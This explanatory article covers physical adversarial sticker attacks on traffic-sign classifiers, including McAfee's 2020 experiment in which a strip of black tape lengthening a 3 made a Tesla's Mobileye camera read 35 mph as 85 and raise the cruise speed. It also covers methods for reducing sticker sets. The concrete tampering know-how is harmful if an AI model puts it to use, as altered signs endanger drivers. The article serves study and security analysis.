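# How few stickers can make a traffic-sign classifier misread a sign

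## How a camera reads a traffic sign, and how a sticker can mislead it

Traffic-sign recognition in modern cars reads road signs through a camera behind the windshield. It finds a sign in the picture, identifies its type, and shows the result to the driver, often as a speed limit on the dashboard. The function is common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found such cameras in at least thirteen.

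Anyone with access to a sign can try to make a car's software misread it by sticking pieces of paper, vinyl or tape on its face. In the best-known case, one strip of black tape made the camera of a 2016 Tesla read a 35 mph limit as 85. The number and size of the pieces needed depend first on how the car processes the camera's picture before displaying a result on the dashboard.

### From the camera to the dashboard

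Møgelmose, Trivedi and Moeslund (2012), in *Vision-Based Traffic Sign Detection and Analysis for Intelligent Driver Assistance Systems*, split the work into detection, which locates signs in the image, and classification, which determines their type. Current systems still follow that split. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, built one on a small onboard computer and drove it around for 55 minutes. A stop sign would pass through it like this:

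1. The camera delivers a video frame. A detector, which is a model that finds where signs are in a whole camera image, draws a box around the sign without naming its type.
2. A tracker matches the box to boxes in earlier frames, so that the software treats them all as one physical sign. Boxes below a minimum size drop out here.
3. The software widens the box a little, cuts that part out of the frame (the crop) and resizes it to a fixed size.
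4. A classifier, which is a model that takes the cropped picture and gives a score to each type of sign it knows, picks the type with the highest score. This one knows 41 types.
5. The software keeps the last five readings of the sign and takes the most frequent one. When that label has come up often enough, with a high enough average confidence, the software locks it, and only strong contrary evidence changes it afterwards.

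A dashboard would then show the locked label. In a self-driving car, the label would go to the software that plans the route and works the brakes. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) describes how each of these stages relies on the output of the one before it.

Some systems use two models. In *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026), the detector also sorts signs into four broad groups (prohibitory, mandatory, danger and other), and a small classifier then picks one of 35 exact types. Other systems use a single model that efficiently locates and names signs in one pass, but according to Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, performance suffers as the number of sign types grows.

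The resizing in step 3 matters a good deal for small stickers because shrinking a large image discards detail. Classifiers of this kind need input of one fixed size. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) reports that two of the leading teams in the German benchmark competition scaled every sign to 32 by 32 or 48 by 48 pixels. An American stop sign is about 76 cm across, so if it fills a 32-pixel square, each pixel covers roughly 2.4 cm and a sticker 5 cm wide is about two pixels wide. A sign far down the road may be only 15 pixels wide in the original frame, which makes the same sticker about one pixel wide, and enlarging the image adds no real detail.

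The vote in step 5 matters too, because one misread frame may not reach the dashboard. Experiments on a classifier alone stop at step 4, so they don't test the vote. In the system Mishra's team built, combining readings over time raised classification accuracy by 10.58 percentage points compared with reading each frame alone. The team also found that leading sign-recognition models scored 20 to 30 points lower on continuous video than on separate images, on a standard measure of detection accuracy.

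### Scores, confidences and the margin

The classifier's output begins as a list of raw scores, one for each sign type. A formula called softmax turns them into confidences that add up to 100%: it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them. Take an invented classifier that knows only three types of sign, and a stop sign before and after somebody puts a sticker on it:

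| Sign type | Score, clean | Confidence, clean | Score, with sticker | Confidence, with sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4.0 | 84% | 2.5 | 35% |
| Speed limit 45 | 2.0 | 11% | 3.0 | 57% |
| Yield | 1.0 | 4% | 1.0 | 8% |

The margin is the score of the correct sign type minus the highest score among the wrong types. Here it starts at 2.0 and ends at −0.5. The classifier always outputs the type with the highest score, so its answer changes when the margin falls below zero. A sticker can cause this without covering the word STOP or making the sign look like a speed limit sign to a person. The classifier's confidence is only a rescaled score, so a confidence of 84% does not mean that it is right 84% of the time.

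Published experiments usually give confidences, and the same subtraction works on those. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from fifteen combinations of distance and angle. From 15 feet away, head-on, the classifier gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 0.79 and "stop" 0.05. From 5 feet, at an angle of 15 degrees, it gave them 0.39 and 0.30. The classifier misread the sign in both pictures, though in the second a slight change of light or position might have restored the right answer.

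### What counts as an attack, and as a success

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) contrasts two ways of making one from a picture of a sign: imperceptible changes to pixels across the whole image, or plainly visible changes within a small area. Imperceptible changes are poorly suited to real street signs. Eykholt's team point out that a camera may not register them, and that an attacker cannot control the trees and buildings behind the sign.

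A patch is a bounded region of altered pixels, whether someone pastes it into an image file or prints it and attaches it to an object. A sticker is any opaque piece of paper, vinyl or tape on the face of a sign, and is the unit counted when asking how few are enough. A poster is a printed sheet that covers the whole face of the sign with an altered picture of it. These terms are easy to confuse in the literature. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, for example, Etim and Szefer (2025) drew black and white rectangles onto Street View pictures because altering real signs would be unsafe, so their results concern patches that stand in for stickers.

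A targeted attack must make the classifier give one chosen wrong answer, while an untargeted attack is easier because any wrong answer counts. Eykholt's team also printed a poster of a right-turn sign with a subtly altered arrow and photographed it from fifteen positions. The classifier returned the intended answer, "stop", in eleven of them and "yield" or "added lane" in the other four. The success rate was therefore 73% as a targeted attack and 100% as an untargeted one. A hiding attack instead targets the detector, making the system overlook the sign.

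Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's inner workings and can calculate how each pixel affects each score. Eykholt's team worked this way. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge but may still be able to submit pictures and see the model's confidence scores. Zimmer's team suggest that a car's debug interface might allow this. Attackers who can't do this rely on transfer, which means they build the attack on their own model and hope it also works on the one in the car. Wang's team regard transfer as the most realistic threat to commercial systems because manufacturers keep their software closed.

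The success rate is the share of images that the classifier misreads in the intended way. Because classifiers get some blurred or badly lit pictures wrong even without stickers, Eykholt's team also photographed the clean sign from the same distance and angle as the altered one, and left out every pair in which the classifier misread the clean sign. Suppose there are 15 pairs, the classifier reads the clean sign correctly in 12, and the stickers produce the intended error in 9 of those 12. The success rate is then 9 out of 12, or 75%.

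### LISA, GTSRB and the classifiers trained on them

Much of the research on misread signs uses two collections of photographs. Møgelmose's team assembled the American one, LISA, because public collections of American signs were lacking. UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* contains 7,855 labelled signs of 47 types, the smallest 6 by 6 pixels. Stallkamp's team made the German one, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), by cropping 51,840 images of 43 sign types from about ten hours of daytime driving video, with thirty images of each physical sign as the car passed it. Each GTSRB image shows a single sign with a narrow border, so the collection suits training a classifier but not a detector, which needs whole street scenes.

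By the time of that competition, good classifiers had caught up with people on clean pictures. The best entry, a committee of neural networks, read 99.46% of the GTSRB test images correctly, against an average of 98.84% for human volunteers. When the classifiers made mistakes, most of them tended to confuse signs of the same family, recognising the round shape of a speed limit sign but getting the number wrong.

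Eykholt's team trained the two classifiers that many later sticker experiments also use. LISA-CNN is a small neural network with three convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns, and a final layer that combines the results into scores. It covers only the 17 most common sign types in LISA and classifies 91% of the clean test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN has a somewhat more elaborate design and reaches 95.7%. The team had no German stop signs to put stickers on, so it replaced the ones in GTSRB-CNN's data with American stop signs.

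LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN are research models, not the ones cars run. Neither includes a detector, a tracker or a vote over several frames, and in the main experiments a person cropped every picture by hand so that the sign sat where the attack required it. When the team cropped at random instead, keeping most or all of the sign in view, the targeted success rate of one set of stickers against LISA-CNN fell from 100% to an average of 70%. For GTSRB-CNN, it fell from 80% to 60%. Etim and Szefer, who used LISA-CNN in 2025, call it the most common model for traffic-sign recognition, which may well be true of papers about attacks. A success rate against it is evidence about a small, old classifier, and only a test on a particular car can show whether the same stickers would work on that car.

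### Three meanings of "minimal"

A "minimal" sticker attack can mean the one with the fewest stickers, the one that covers the least area, or the one people are least likely to notice. These are different goals, and papers do not always specify which one.

Suppose that two arrangements both make a classifier misread a stop sign. One is a single sticker, 20 cm square, and the other is three stickers, each 5 cm square. The first uses fewer stickers but covers much more of the sign. Its area is 400 square centimetres, about 8% of the sign, while the three small stickers together cover 75, less than 2%. Which of the two a driver would notice also depends on colour and position, which neither count nor area measures. A large red sticker on the red background might pass for a repair, while three black squares on the white letters might catch the eye at once.

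Etim and Szefer's measurements cover only three signs, a very small sample, but they show that the number of stickers and their total area are not interchangeable measures. They tried rectangles of many sizes on pictures of a stop, a yield and a merge sign, always in the same position on all three, and recorded LISA-CNN's average confidence in the wrong answer. A single black rectangle, 25% by 40% of the sign's dimensions, produced an average of 56%. So did a pair of narrow rectangles, one black and one white, each 10% by 50%. In both cases the total area is a tenth of the rectangle that encloses the sign, so using a second sticker saved no area. Increasing the area sometimes lowered the average. With a single white rectangle, it peaked at 43% for a size of 25% by 35% and dropped to 19% when the rectangle grew to half the sign's width and height.

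Some researchers fix the total area that the stickers cover and vary the number of stickers. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) tests attacks with several square stickers that cover about 5% of the image's pixels, a commonly studied setting, and treats the number of squares as a separate choice. Calculating where to place the stickers is a separate problem.

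Being hard to notice is the most difficult of the three goals to measure because it depends on people. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) reason that drivers look at the digits and arrows in the middle of a sign, so they place their patches along its edge and adjust the colour, texture and fine detail to blend in. Their method doesn't consider the number of stickers, and a band along the edge can easily cover more of the sign than a small square in the middle. Eykholt's team took nearly the opposite approach, making some of their stickers large and in full view but shaping them like graffiti, which they reasoned people see on signs so often that they ignore it. Zimmer's team used no stickers. They shone an infrared lamp through a printed film onto the sign, which changes the picture in a camera without an infrared filter but is invisible to passing drivers.

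## The McAfee experiment: from four stickers to one strip of tape

A strip of tape made a Tesla display 85 in front of a 35 mph sign. The change was close to minimal in all three senses, since it used one piece of tape, covered roughly 0.2% of the sign, and many people who looked at it noticed nothing odd. The experiment was part of an 18-month project at the security company McAfee. The main account is the company's blog post *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (19 February 2020), where ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems. Steve Povolny and Shivangee Trivedi wrote the post for a general readership, and it contains very few numbers.

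### From stop signs to speed limits

The team began by repeating published attacks on stop signs, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, who computed their stickers with a method called RP2. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) calls the RP2 paper seminal. For these attacks, McAfee built its own classifier, which took its pictures from a webcam. According to a companion post, McAfee's *Introduction and Application of Model Hacking* (2020), the team used the LISA photographs, and the classifier coped well with partly covered signs and changes in light and viewing angle.

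At first the team altered only image files. It then made physical stickers, choosing their colour, size and position to fool the classifier. One set made the webcam system read a real stop sign as "added lane".

Speed-limit signs were a more promising target than stop signs, because cars at the time did not brake for stop signs on their own. Some cars already used a camera from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems, to read the speed limit and display it, and McAfee suspected that functions that control the car might also use the number.

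Speed limit signs were harder to attack. The webcam classifier still read the sign correctly when the team covered part of it or placed stickers on it at random. In one published picture, it reads a 35 mph sign correctly with 95.93% confidence. Stickers in carefully chosen positions eventually made it read 35 as 45. One of these attacks also worked on three widely used image classifiers, Inception-V3, VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

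The random stickers served as a control. They did not make the webcam classifier misread the sign, which suggests that the errors came from where the successful stickers were placed and not from clutter alone. McAfee doesn't say how many random arrangements it tried.

### The stickers on two Teslas

McAfee employees lent the team two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both had Mobileye's EyeQ3, a closed system whose inner workings the team did not know. McAfee planned to rely on transfer, reasoning that if two systems both classify a sign by its pixel values, an attack on one should also work on the other.

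The stickers worked "almost immediately", according to McAfee, and did so repeatedly. The Model X displayed 85.

The reading of 85 is a little surprising, since the published pictures of the webcam tests show 35 misread as 45. If the team used the same stickers on the car, as its account implies, the attack transferred but produced a different wrong reading. McAfee calls the Tesla result a targeted misclassification but never mentions choosing 85 in advance, so the evidence supports a successful untargeted attack that happened to produce a high number.

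The team then removed stickers to find out when the camera would read the sign correctly again, but the display kept showing the wrong limit. They ended with one piece of black electrical tape, about two inches long, that lengthened the middle bar of the 3, and the camera still read the limit as 85.

### From the display to the cruise control

The team wanted to know whether a misread sign could change the car's speed, not just the number on its display. They read an owners' forum, where people disagreed about whether Tesla's cruise control could take its speed from road signs. But Tesla stated in its release notes that drivers could set the cruise control to the speed determined by Speed Assist, a feature from 2014.

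Trivedi tested this with Mark Bereza, a McAfee colleague who owned a suitable Tesla. Stumpf (2020) describes the film of the test in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*. The car is rolling slowly when an 85 appears on the instrument panel, and it accelerates as soon as the driver switches on the cruise control. McAfee's team braked well before 85 mph, and Stumpf says the test ended at 50 mph. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reported that both models sped up by 50 mph, but this looks like the difference between the two speed limits, not a measurement.

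The Tesla sped up after passing an altered sign only if the driver also double-tapped a lever at the right moment. McAfee writes that the trick seemed to work only on the "first implementation" of the cruise control, which could mean the first time the driver engaged it or the first version of the software. Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, describes a particular sequence of switching on the function and encountering the sign, which fits the first reading better. The trade magazine Ratchet+Wrench reported that Povolny could not explain why the order mattered because the system was closed to outsiders.

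McAfee also reports that the cruise control engaged in 100% of the cases where the camera had misread the sign. Its post does not say on what share of approaches the camera misread the sign. Stumpf points out that the cruise control mainly adjusts to the car in front, so the tape could not have made the Tesla drive at 85 regardless of what was ahead, or ram stopped traffic.

### Which cars the result covers

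The experiment involved two cars with the same generation of camera, the Mobileye EyeQ3, so it is evidence about only one product. Tesla used the EyeQ3 from September 2014 to October 2016, and Stumpf estimates that around 50,000 of its cars were vulnerable. Audi, Mazda and Nissan also sold cars with the EyeQ3, but Stumpf found no sign that anyone had tried the tape on those. McAfee's figure of over 40 million vehicles refers to Mobileye's cameras in general.

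The team also tested one 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, which did not misread the sign. McAfee calls this testing "very limited" and doesn't name the car. Mobileye had told McAfee that newer versions dealt with the problem. The result is consistent with that, but also with the new camera merely having different weak spots. To find out which was true, the team would have had to search for new stickers that fool the new camera, as it had done with the webcam, and it doesn't report doing so.

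McAfee told Tesla about its findings on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October. Neither company announced plans to change the existing system. Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review, and owners could not upgrade those cars to the newer hardware.

McAfee wrote in its post that the newest Teslas in 2020 had dropped Mobileye and did not appear to read traffic signs. That remark is now out of date, as Wang and colleagues later found evidence of sign-reading cameras in Tesla's own published material and included the brand in their list. Nobody can infer from McAfee's experiment how these newer systems would respond to the tape.

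### What the removals show

McAfee wanted to know at what point the stickers would stop working, but it describes no arrangement that failed on the Teslas. Setting its results for the two cameras side by side shows how much is missing:

| On the 35 mph sign | Webcam classifier | EyeQ3 in the Teslas |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Correct | No result given |
| Stickers in random places | Correct | No result given |
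| Stickers in chosen positions | Misread, as 45 in the published pictures | Misread as 85 |
| Fewer stickers | No result given | Still misread, no details |
| One strip of tape | No result given | Misread as 85 |

The attack on this camera needs only one sticker. Without it the sign is clean, and the EyeQ3 presumably read clean signs correctly, though McAfee doesn't mention checking. A working set of stickers is called one-minimal if the attack fails when any single sticker is removed, so a single working sticker automatically qualifies. The smallest size that works is unknown, because McAfee used two inches of tape and doesn't report trying a shorter or thinner strip.

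The number also depends on the camera. McAfee says the four stickers were in the only places where they could confuse its webcam. If so, the homemade classifier withstood marks that a commercial system did not. The Tesla result therefore doesn't show that one sticker is generally enough, nor does the webcam result show that four are generally necessary.

A more serious gap is that the team describes no control test with the cars' EyeQ3, although it had shown that randomly placed stickers did not fool the webcam classifier. Putting the same tape on the 5, or on the blank part of the sign, would have shown whether the position mattered. It is very plausible that the tape worked because it altered the 3, but this is untested.

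McAfee published the details of its trials in a separate "test matrix", which was supposed to list the number of tests, the conditions and the equipment. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* linked to it and called the tests exhaustive. McAfee's link no longer opens the document, and several searches turned up no other copy. Without it, readers can't calculate a success rate for the tape or tell how it performed at different distances and in different light. McAfee says that its earlier lab attacks withstood changes in angle, lighting and reflectivity, though imperfectly, but doesn't say whether the single strip did too.

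### Was the tape one of the four stickers?

The usual summary is that McAfee reduced four stickers to one, which implies that three came off and one stayed on. McAfee's wording partly supports this. The company writes that the team kept removing stickers "all the way down to a single piece of black electrical tape", and it also calls the tape a "tiny piece of sticker".

However, the tape was probably a substitute that someone on the team chose by eye, perhaps for a spot where one of the stickers had been, though McAfee never says so. The picture captions distinguish "adversarial stickers" from a "black tape attack". The earlier stickers were noticeable and made for the purpose, whereas the tape was ordinary electrical tape. Gizmodo's report on the study also treated the tape as different from the stickers that had partly covered the 3.

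What the experiment shows depends on whether the tape was one of the original four stickers. If it was, an attack developed on a webcam already included a mark that could fool the EyeQ3 by itself, and the team found it by removing the others. If the team chose the tape by hand, the earlier work may have contributed little more than the hint to look at the 3. The experiment would then show that a person with tape and no computer can sometimes make the system misread a sign, and the strip would not really be the result of a reduction.

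A person could plausibly choose the strip by hand, just from the shapes of the digits. A 3 is open on the left, while an 8 has two closed loops that meet in the middle. Extending the 3's middle bar to the left adds black where only an 8 would have it, although both gaps stay open.

An earlier experiment on another Mobileye product may help explain why the result was 85 and not a number between 35 and 85. *MobilBye* (2019) tested a Mobileye 630 PRO by projecting signs with unusual speed limits in front of it. The device displayed 69 as 60, 71 as 70 and 88 as 80, and it did not react to 27 or 43. It apparently displayed only limits from a fixed set, and in the first three cases it chose the one with the same first digit. If the EyeQ3 worked in a similar way, a 3 that looked slightly like an 8 would have left it choosing between 35 and 85. The pattern is not perfect, though, because the 630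 PRO displayed 180 as 110.

Mistakes of this size also occur in other cars. A photograph in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) shows a BMW displaying 80 mph in a 30 mph urban area. Misreading the 3 as an 8 would explain the error, but the caption gives no cause. The next photograph shows another possible source of error, speed limit stickers on the back of a truck trailer.

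### How much of the sign the tape covered

McAfee gives the length of the tape but not its width or the size of the sign, so any figure for the area rests on assumptions. A common black electrical tape, 3M's *Scotch® Super 33+ Vinyl Electrical Tape*, is 0.75 inches wide. The smallest standard speed limit sign for conventional American roads measures 24 by 30 inches, according to SlashGear's *Why Are Some Speed Limit Signs Smaller Than Others?*. This gives:

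- tape: 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 square inches
- sign: 24 × 30 = 720 square inches
- share: 1.5 / 720 = 0.0021, or about 0.2%

Because "approximately 2 inches" could mean about 1.5 to 2.5 inches, the tape might cover between 0.16% and 0.26% of the sign. It would cover less than 0.1% of a 36 by 48 inch expressway sign, but a 35 mph limit is more typical of an ordinary road.

Many patch experiments allow changes to 5% of the image, 24 times as much as the tape covers. In a picture of the sign scaled to 32 by 32 pixels, the tape would cover about two of the 1,024 pixels. The EyeQ3 may well have worked with a higher-resolution image.

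The tape's share of the whole sign understates the change. Most of a speed limit sign is white space and the words SPEED LIMIT, which are the same on every sign. Only the first digit distinguishes 35 from 85. If the 3 filled a box of about 6 by 10 inches, the tape covered 2.5% of that box, twelve times its share of the sign. The tape was also in one of the few places where a 3 and an 8 differ.

### Mobileye's objection

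A Mobileye spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company did not regard McAfee's experiment as an adversarial attack because the stickers "can confuse a human eye." The company also suggested to MIT Technology Review that even a person would read the modified sign as 85.

Gizmodo replied that this might be true of the larger stickers that covered part of the 3, but not necessarily of the tape. Jalopnik wrote that no sober, sighted person would be fooled. McAfee reported that many people who saw the sign did not realise that anyone had altered it.

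Under the usual definition, which McAfee also uses, the tape counts as an adversarial example because the team altered the sign on purpose and the camera gave the wrong speed limit. The definition does not require people to read the sign correctly, so the tape qualifies even if some drivers would have made the same error.

But the objection has some force, because a reading can only be called a mistake if we know the right one. If someone had repainted the 3 as a perfect 8, every driver would read 85, and a camera that displayed 85 would be reading the sign correctly, even though the legal limit would still be 35. Mobileye in effect argues that the tape is equivalent to that paint, which would be reasonable if most people did read the taped sign as 85.

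McAfee's remark about its viewers does not settle this, because someone who noticed nothing unusual could have read the sign as 35, which would support McAfee, or as 85, which would support Mobileye. McAfee doesn't say how many people looked, from how far away, or what number they read. Some may have known beforehand that it was a 35 mph sign. The journalists who found the sign perfectly legible certainly knew, and they were looking at a still photograph.

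Researchers could test whether people misread the taped sign too by showing it for a fraction of a second, at the size it appears from a moving car, to people who don't know the real limit, mixed in with clean signs for 35 and 85. If nearly everyone read 35, the tape would be an adversarial example even by Mobileye's stricter standard, but if half read 85, the company would have a good point. None of the accounts of the study mentions such a test. For now, the photographs support McAfee's case, since the 3 still looks like a 3 with an overlong bar, but someone studying a photograph isn't under the time pressure of driving.

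Mobileye's other arguments were about how dangerous the misreading was. The company said that it had designed the system to assist human drivers, and that self-driving cars would use other data too, such as maps built from many vehicles' observations. Jalopnik added that nearly any driver would suspect an error on seeing even a real 85 mph sign on a busy city street. McAfee largely agreed that the immediate risk was low. Povolny told Beene it was "quite improbable" that anyone would try this on real roads before cars became truly autonomous.

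## Removing stickers one by one as a test procedure

McAfee went from four stickers to one strip of tape without describing a fixed rule for what to remove and when to stop. Software engineers have had such a rule for decades. They use it to shrink a file that crashes a program to the few lines responsible. On a traffic sign, it works like this:

1. Choose a pass mark, such as a success rate of 80%, and check that the full set of stickers reaches it. Any set that reaches the pass mark is a working set.
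2. Take one sticker off and test the sign again.
3. If the remaining stickers still reach the pass mark, leave that sticker off. If they don't, put it back in the same place.
4. Repeat this with the other stickers.
5. Stop when taking off any one of the remaining stickers would make the attack fail.

The stickers left at the end form a one-minimal set, which can be larger than the smallest working set. Every smallest working set is one-minimal, because if it still worked without one of its stickers, the rest would be a smaller working set.

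### Why the order matters

Suppose stickers A, B, C and D together make a classifier misread a sign in 95% of photographs, and the pass mark is 80%. The invented success rates below show what happens when two testers remove the same stickers in different orders.

| Step | First tester | Second tester |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ABCD: 95% | ABCD: 95% |
| 1 | Removes D. ABC: 93%, pass | Removes A. BCD: 90%, pass |
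| 2 | Removes C. AB: 88%, pass | Removes B. CD: 86%, pass |
| 3 | Removes B. A: 40%, fail, so B goes back | Removes C. D: 85%, pass |
| 4 | Removes A. B: 55%, fail, so A goes back | Only D is left |
| Result | Two stickers, A and B | One sticker, D |

Both results are one-minimal, but only D is a smallest set. D alone causes the misreading, and so do A and B together. When the first tester removes D, A and B still cause the misreading, so D seems to have contributed almost nothing. The test shows that the remaining stickers are enough, but not what D could do alone, and no later step puts D back.

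If the attack works only when the stickers include D or both A and B, the result depends on which of A, B and D the tester tries removing first. If D is the first of the three, the procedure ends with A and B. Otherwise, it ends with D alone. Of the 24 possible orders, 8 end with two stickers and 16 with one, so a tester who picks an order at random has a one in three chance of reporting that the attack needs two stickers.

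*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind this kind of reduction. One is monotonicity, which means that if a set works, any larger set containing it also works. Another is unambiguity, which means that if two sets both work, the elements they have in common also work. The example is consistent with monotonicity but breaks unambiguity, because AB and D have no stickers in common and a clean sign is not misread. The order of removal can therefore matter even when adding a sticker never stops a set from working.

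The pass mark, meaning the success rate the tester requires, also affects the result. At 90%, A and B together would fail, and at 50%, B alone would be enough. A claim that an attack needs two stickers therefore means little without the pass mark.

### How many tests it takes

If adding a sticker never makes the classifier read a misread sign correctly again, the tester needs to try removing each sticker only once. A sticker that had to be put back can't become removable later, because any later set without it is part of a set that has already failed to cause a misreading. For *n* stickers this takes about *n* tests.

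Adding a sticker could plausibly weaken an attack, though, since Etim and Szefer found that enlarging a white rectangle sometimes weakened theirs. If sticker C weakens sticker A, it may be that A works only with B while C is on the sign, so a tester who removes B first has to put it back. Once C is removed, A might be enough alone, but the tester has already tried removing B and won't find this out. *WDD* (2024) gives a similar case from programming, where a line that defines a variable can be removed only after every line that uses it.

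The remedy is to retry all the remaining stickers after each successful removal. In the worst case, only the last sticker tried in each round can come off. The tester then needs *n* tests in the first round, *n* − 1 in the next and so on, for a total of *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

Repeated rounds guarantee a one-minimal set, but not a smallest one. If stickers can interfere with each other, the sign might be misread with A, B and C together or with A alone, but not with any pair. The procedure would then stop at three stickers because it never removes two at once. To be certain of finding a smallest set, the tester has to try all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of stickers, not counting the clean sign.

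| Stickers | One round | Repeated rounds, worst case | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 |

The programmer MacIver (2019) explains that, because of this growth, practically every reduction tool starts from a known example and simplifies it step by step instead of looking for the perfect answer.

With four stickers, however, there is little reason not to test every combination to find the smallest set that causes the misreading. Fifteen combinations are only five more than the worst case for repeated rounds, and the tester already knows the result for the full set. It makes sense to test single stickers first, then pairs, then threes, and to stop at the first success. In the example, this would find D in at most four tests.

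### Delta debugging

*Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) presents delta debugging, a method for reducing crash reports automatically. In July 1999, the browser project Mozilla had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had simplified, and it was offering volunteers T-shirts for trimming them by hand. In one of these reports, the browser crashed after 95 user actions on a web page of 896 lines. Delta debugging reduced the actions to three and the page to one line.

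*Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller's earlier version of the paper, gives the algorithm in full. The algorithm first cuts the input in half and tests each half. If one half still causes the crash, the search continues there. If neither does, the algorithm cuts the input into quarters, and tests each quarter alone and then everything except that quarter. The pieces get smaller until each is a single element, at which point the method is the same as taking off stickers one at a time. The result is always one-minimal.

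For *n* elements, this takes at most *n*² + 3*n* tests. If a single element causes the failure and every set containing it fails, 2 log₂ *n* tests are enough, so a file of 1,024 lines might need only 20. For four stickers, the worst case is 28 tests, almost twice the 16 possible combinations. Halving helps when most of the input is irrelevant, as it was in the Mozilla web page, but that is less likely with a few stickers designed to work together.

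Removing the last few elements often takes most of the tests. A 755-character C program that crashed a compiler shrank to 188 characters after two tests, but it took 731 more tests to reach a one-minimal version of 77 characters. With another program, 494 tests cut a million random characters to 2,122, and removing one more character took over 10,000 further tests. Newer variants avoid some of this work by skipping tests that seem unlikely to succeed. One, ProbDD, is faster than the original but does not guarantee a one-minimal result, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024).

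Zeller also ran into the problem of several independent causes. The line that crashed Mozilla contained a SELECT tag, which creates a menu. The page had several such tags, but the algorithm returned only one. Zeller suggests running the reduction again on whatever the first run discarded. This would help the first tester in the example, who ended with A and B. Putting only C and D back on the sign gives 86%, and reducing that pair leaves only D. The second run finds only sets that share no sticker with the first result, so it could still miss a working pair such as A and C.

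### Two attacks that remove pixels

Researchers use the same idea on image files, with pixels in place of stickers. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) introduced the pointwise attack in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* and tested it on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The attack adds random black and white dots until the classifier misreads the digit. It then resets the altered pixels to their original values one at a time, keeping each reset only if the digit stays misread, and stops when it can't reset any more. A black-box attacker could use it, because it requires only the classifier's answer, not its scores or inner workings.

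Fooling an ordinary neural network with random dots alone took a median of 44 changed pixels. The pointwise attack took 9, about 1% of the picture. Schott's team ran the attack ten times, which is sensible because each run starts from different random dots and can end with a different set of pixels.

The number also varied widely between classifiers. The same attack needed a median of 36.5 pixels against one of the team's own models, but only 4 against a well-known network trained to withstand faint changes to every pixel. A count of pixels or stickers therefore depends partly on the classifier. It is also only an upper limit on the number needed, since a better attack might need fewer, as Schott's team point out about attacks in general.

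Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed a white-box attack that recalculates the whole alteration after each removal:

1. Allow every pixel to change, and compute a small alteration that makes the classifier give the chosen wrong answer.
2. Estimate how much each pixel contributes, by multiplying the amount it has changed by how strongly the attack's objective, which is based on the classifier's scores, responds to it.
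3. Return the pixel that contributes least to its original value, and never change it again.
4. Compute a new alteration using only the remaining pixels, and go back to step 2. Stop when no alteration works.

Carlini and Wagner call the pixels that remain a "minimal (but possibly not minimum)" set. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 pixels wide, they changed 13 pixels on average, compared with 58 for an older attack that starts with no altered pixels and adds them. Against Inception-V3, which takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, an untargeted attack needed 48 on average, about 0.05% of the picture, and a targeted attack needed about 410. When they always dropped the pixel that had changed least, they ended up with 1.5 times as many altered pixels.

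These figures don't translate into numbers of stickers, because the pixels can be anywhere in the picture and take any colour, whereas a sticker covers one connected area. But step 4 is relevant to real signs. In an ordinary reduction experiment, the remaining stickers stay where they are, so a tester might stop at two even though one would be enough in a slightly different place. Moving or reshaping the remaining stickers after each removal could reduce the number further. If McAfee's team chose its strip of tape by hand, it did something similar by eye.

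### When each test is only a sample

The success rates in the example were exact. Real ones come from a limited number of photographs or drives, and luck affects them.

Suppose a tester takes ten photographs and the classifier misreads the sign in all of them. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is *p*¹⁰, which is about 5% for a rate of 74% and smaller for lower rates. Ten successes in ten therefore show only that the rate is probably above 74%, which statisticians call a one-sided 95% lower bound. With *n* successes and no failures, the bound is 0.05 to the power of 1/*n*. Thirty out of thirty gives a bound of about 90%, and it takes fourteen out of fourteen to show that a set of stickers exceeds 80%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* discusses the reverse problem in medicine, where a small trial produces no side effects and researchers want to know how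 common they could still be.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty frames from one second of video show the sign from nearly the same place in the same light, so they provide little more evidence than one photograph. Thirty separate drives past the sign would be much better evidence, but testing all fifteen combinations of four stickers this way would take 450 drives.

Chance can end a reduction too early or too late. Take the example again, with ten photographs per test and eight misreadings needed to pass:

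- **Too early:** D has a true success rate of 85%, but it gets fewer than eight misreadings 18% of the time. The second tester would then put C back and report that the attack needs two stickers.
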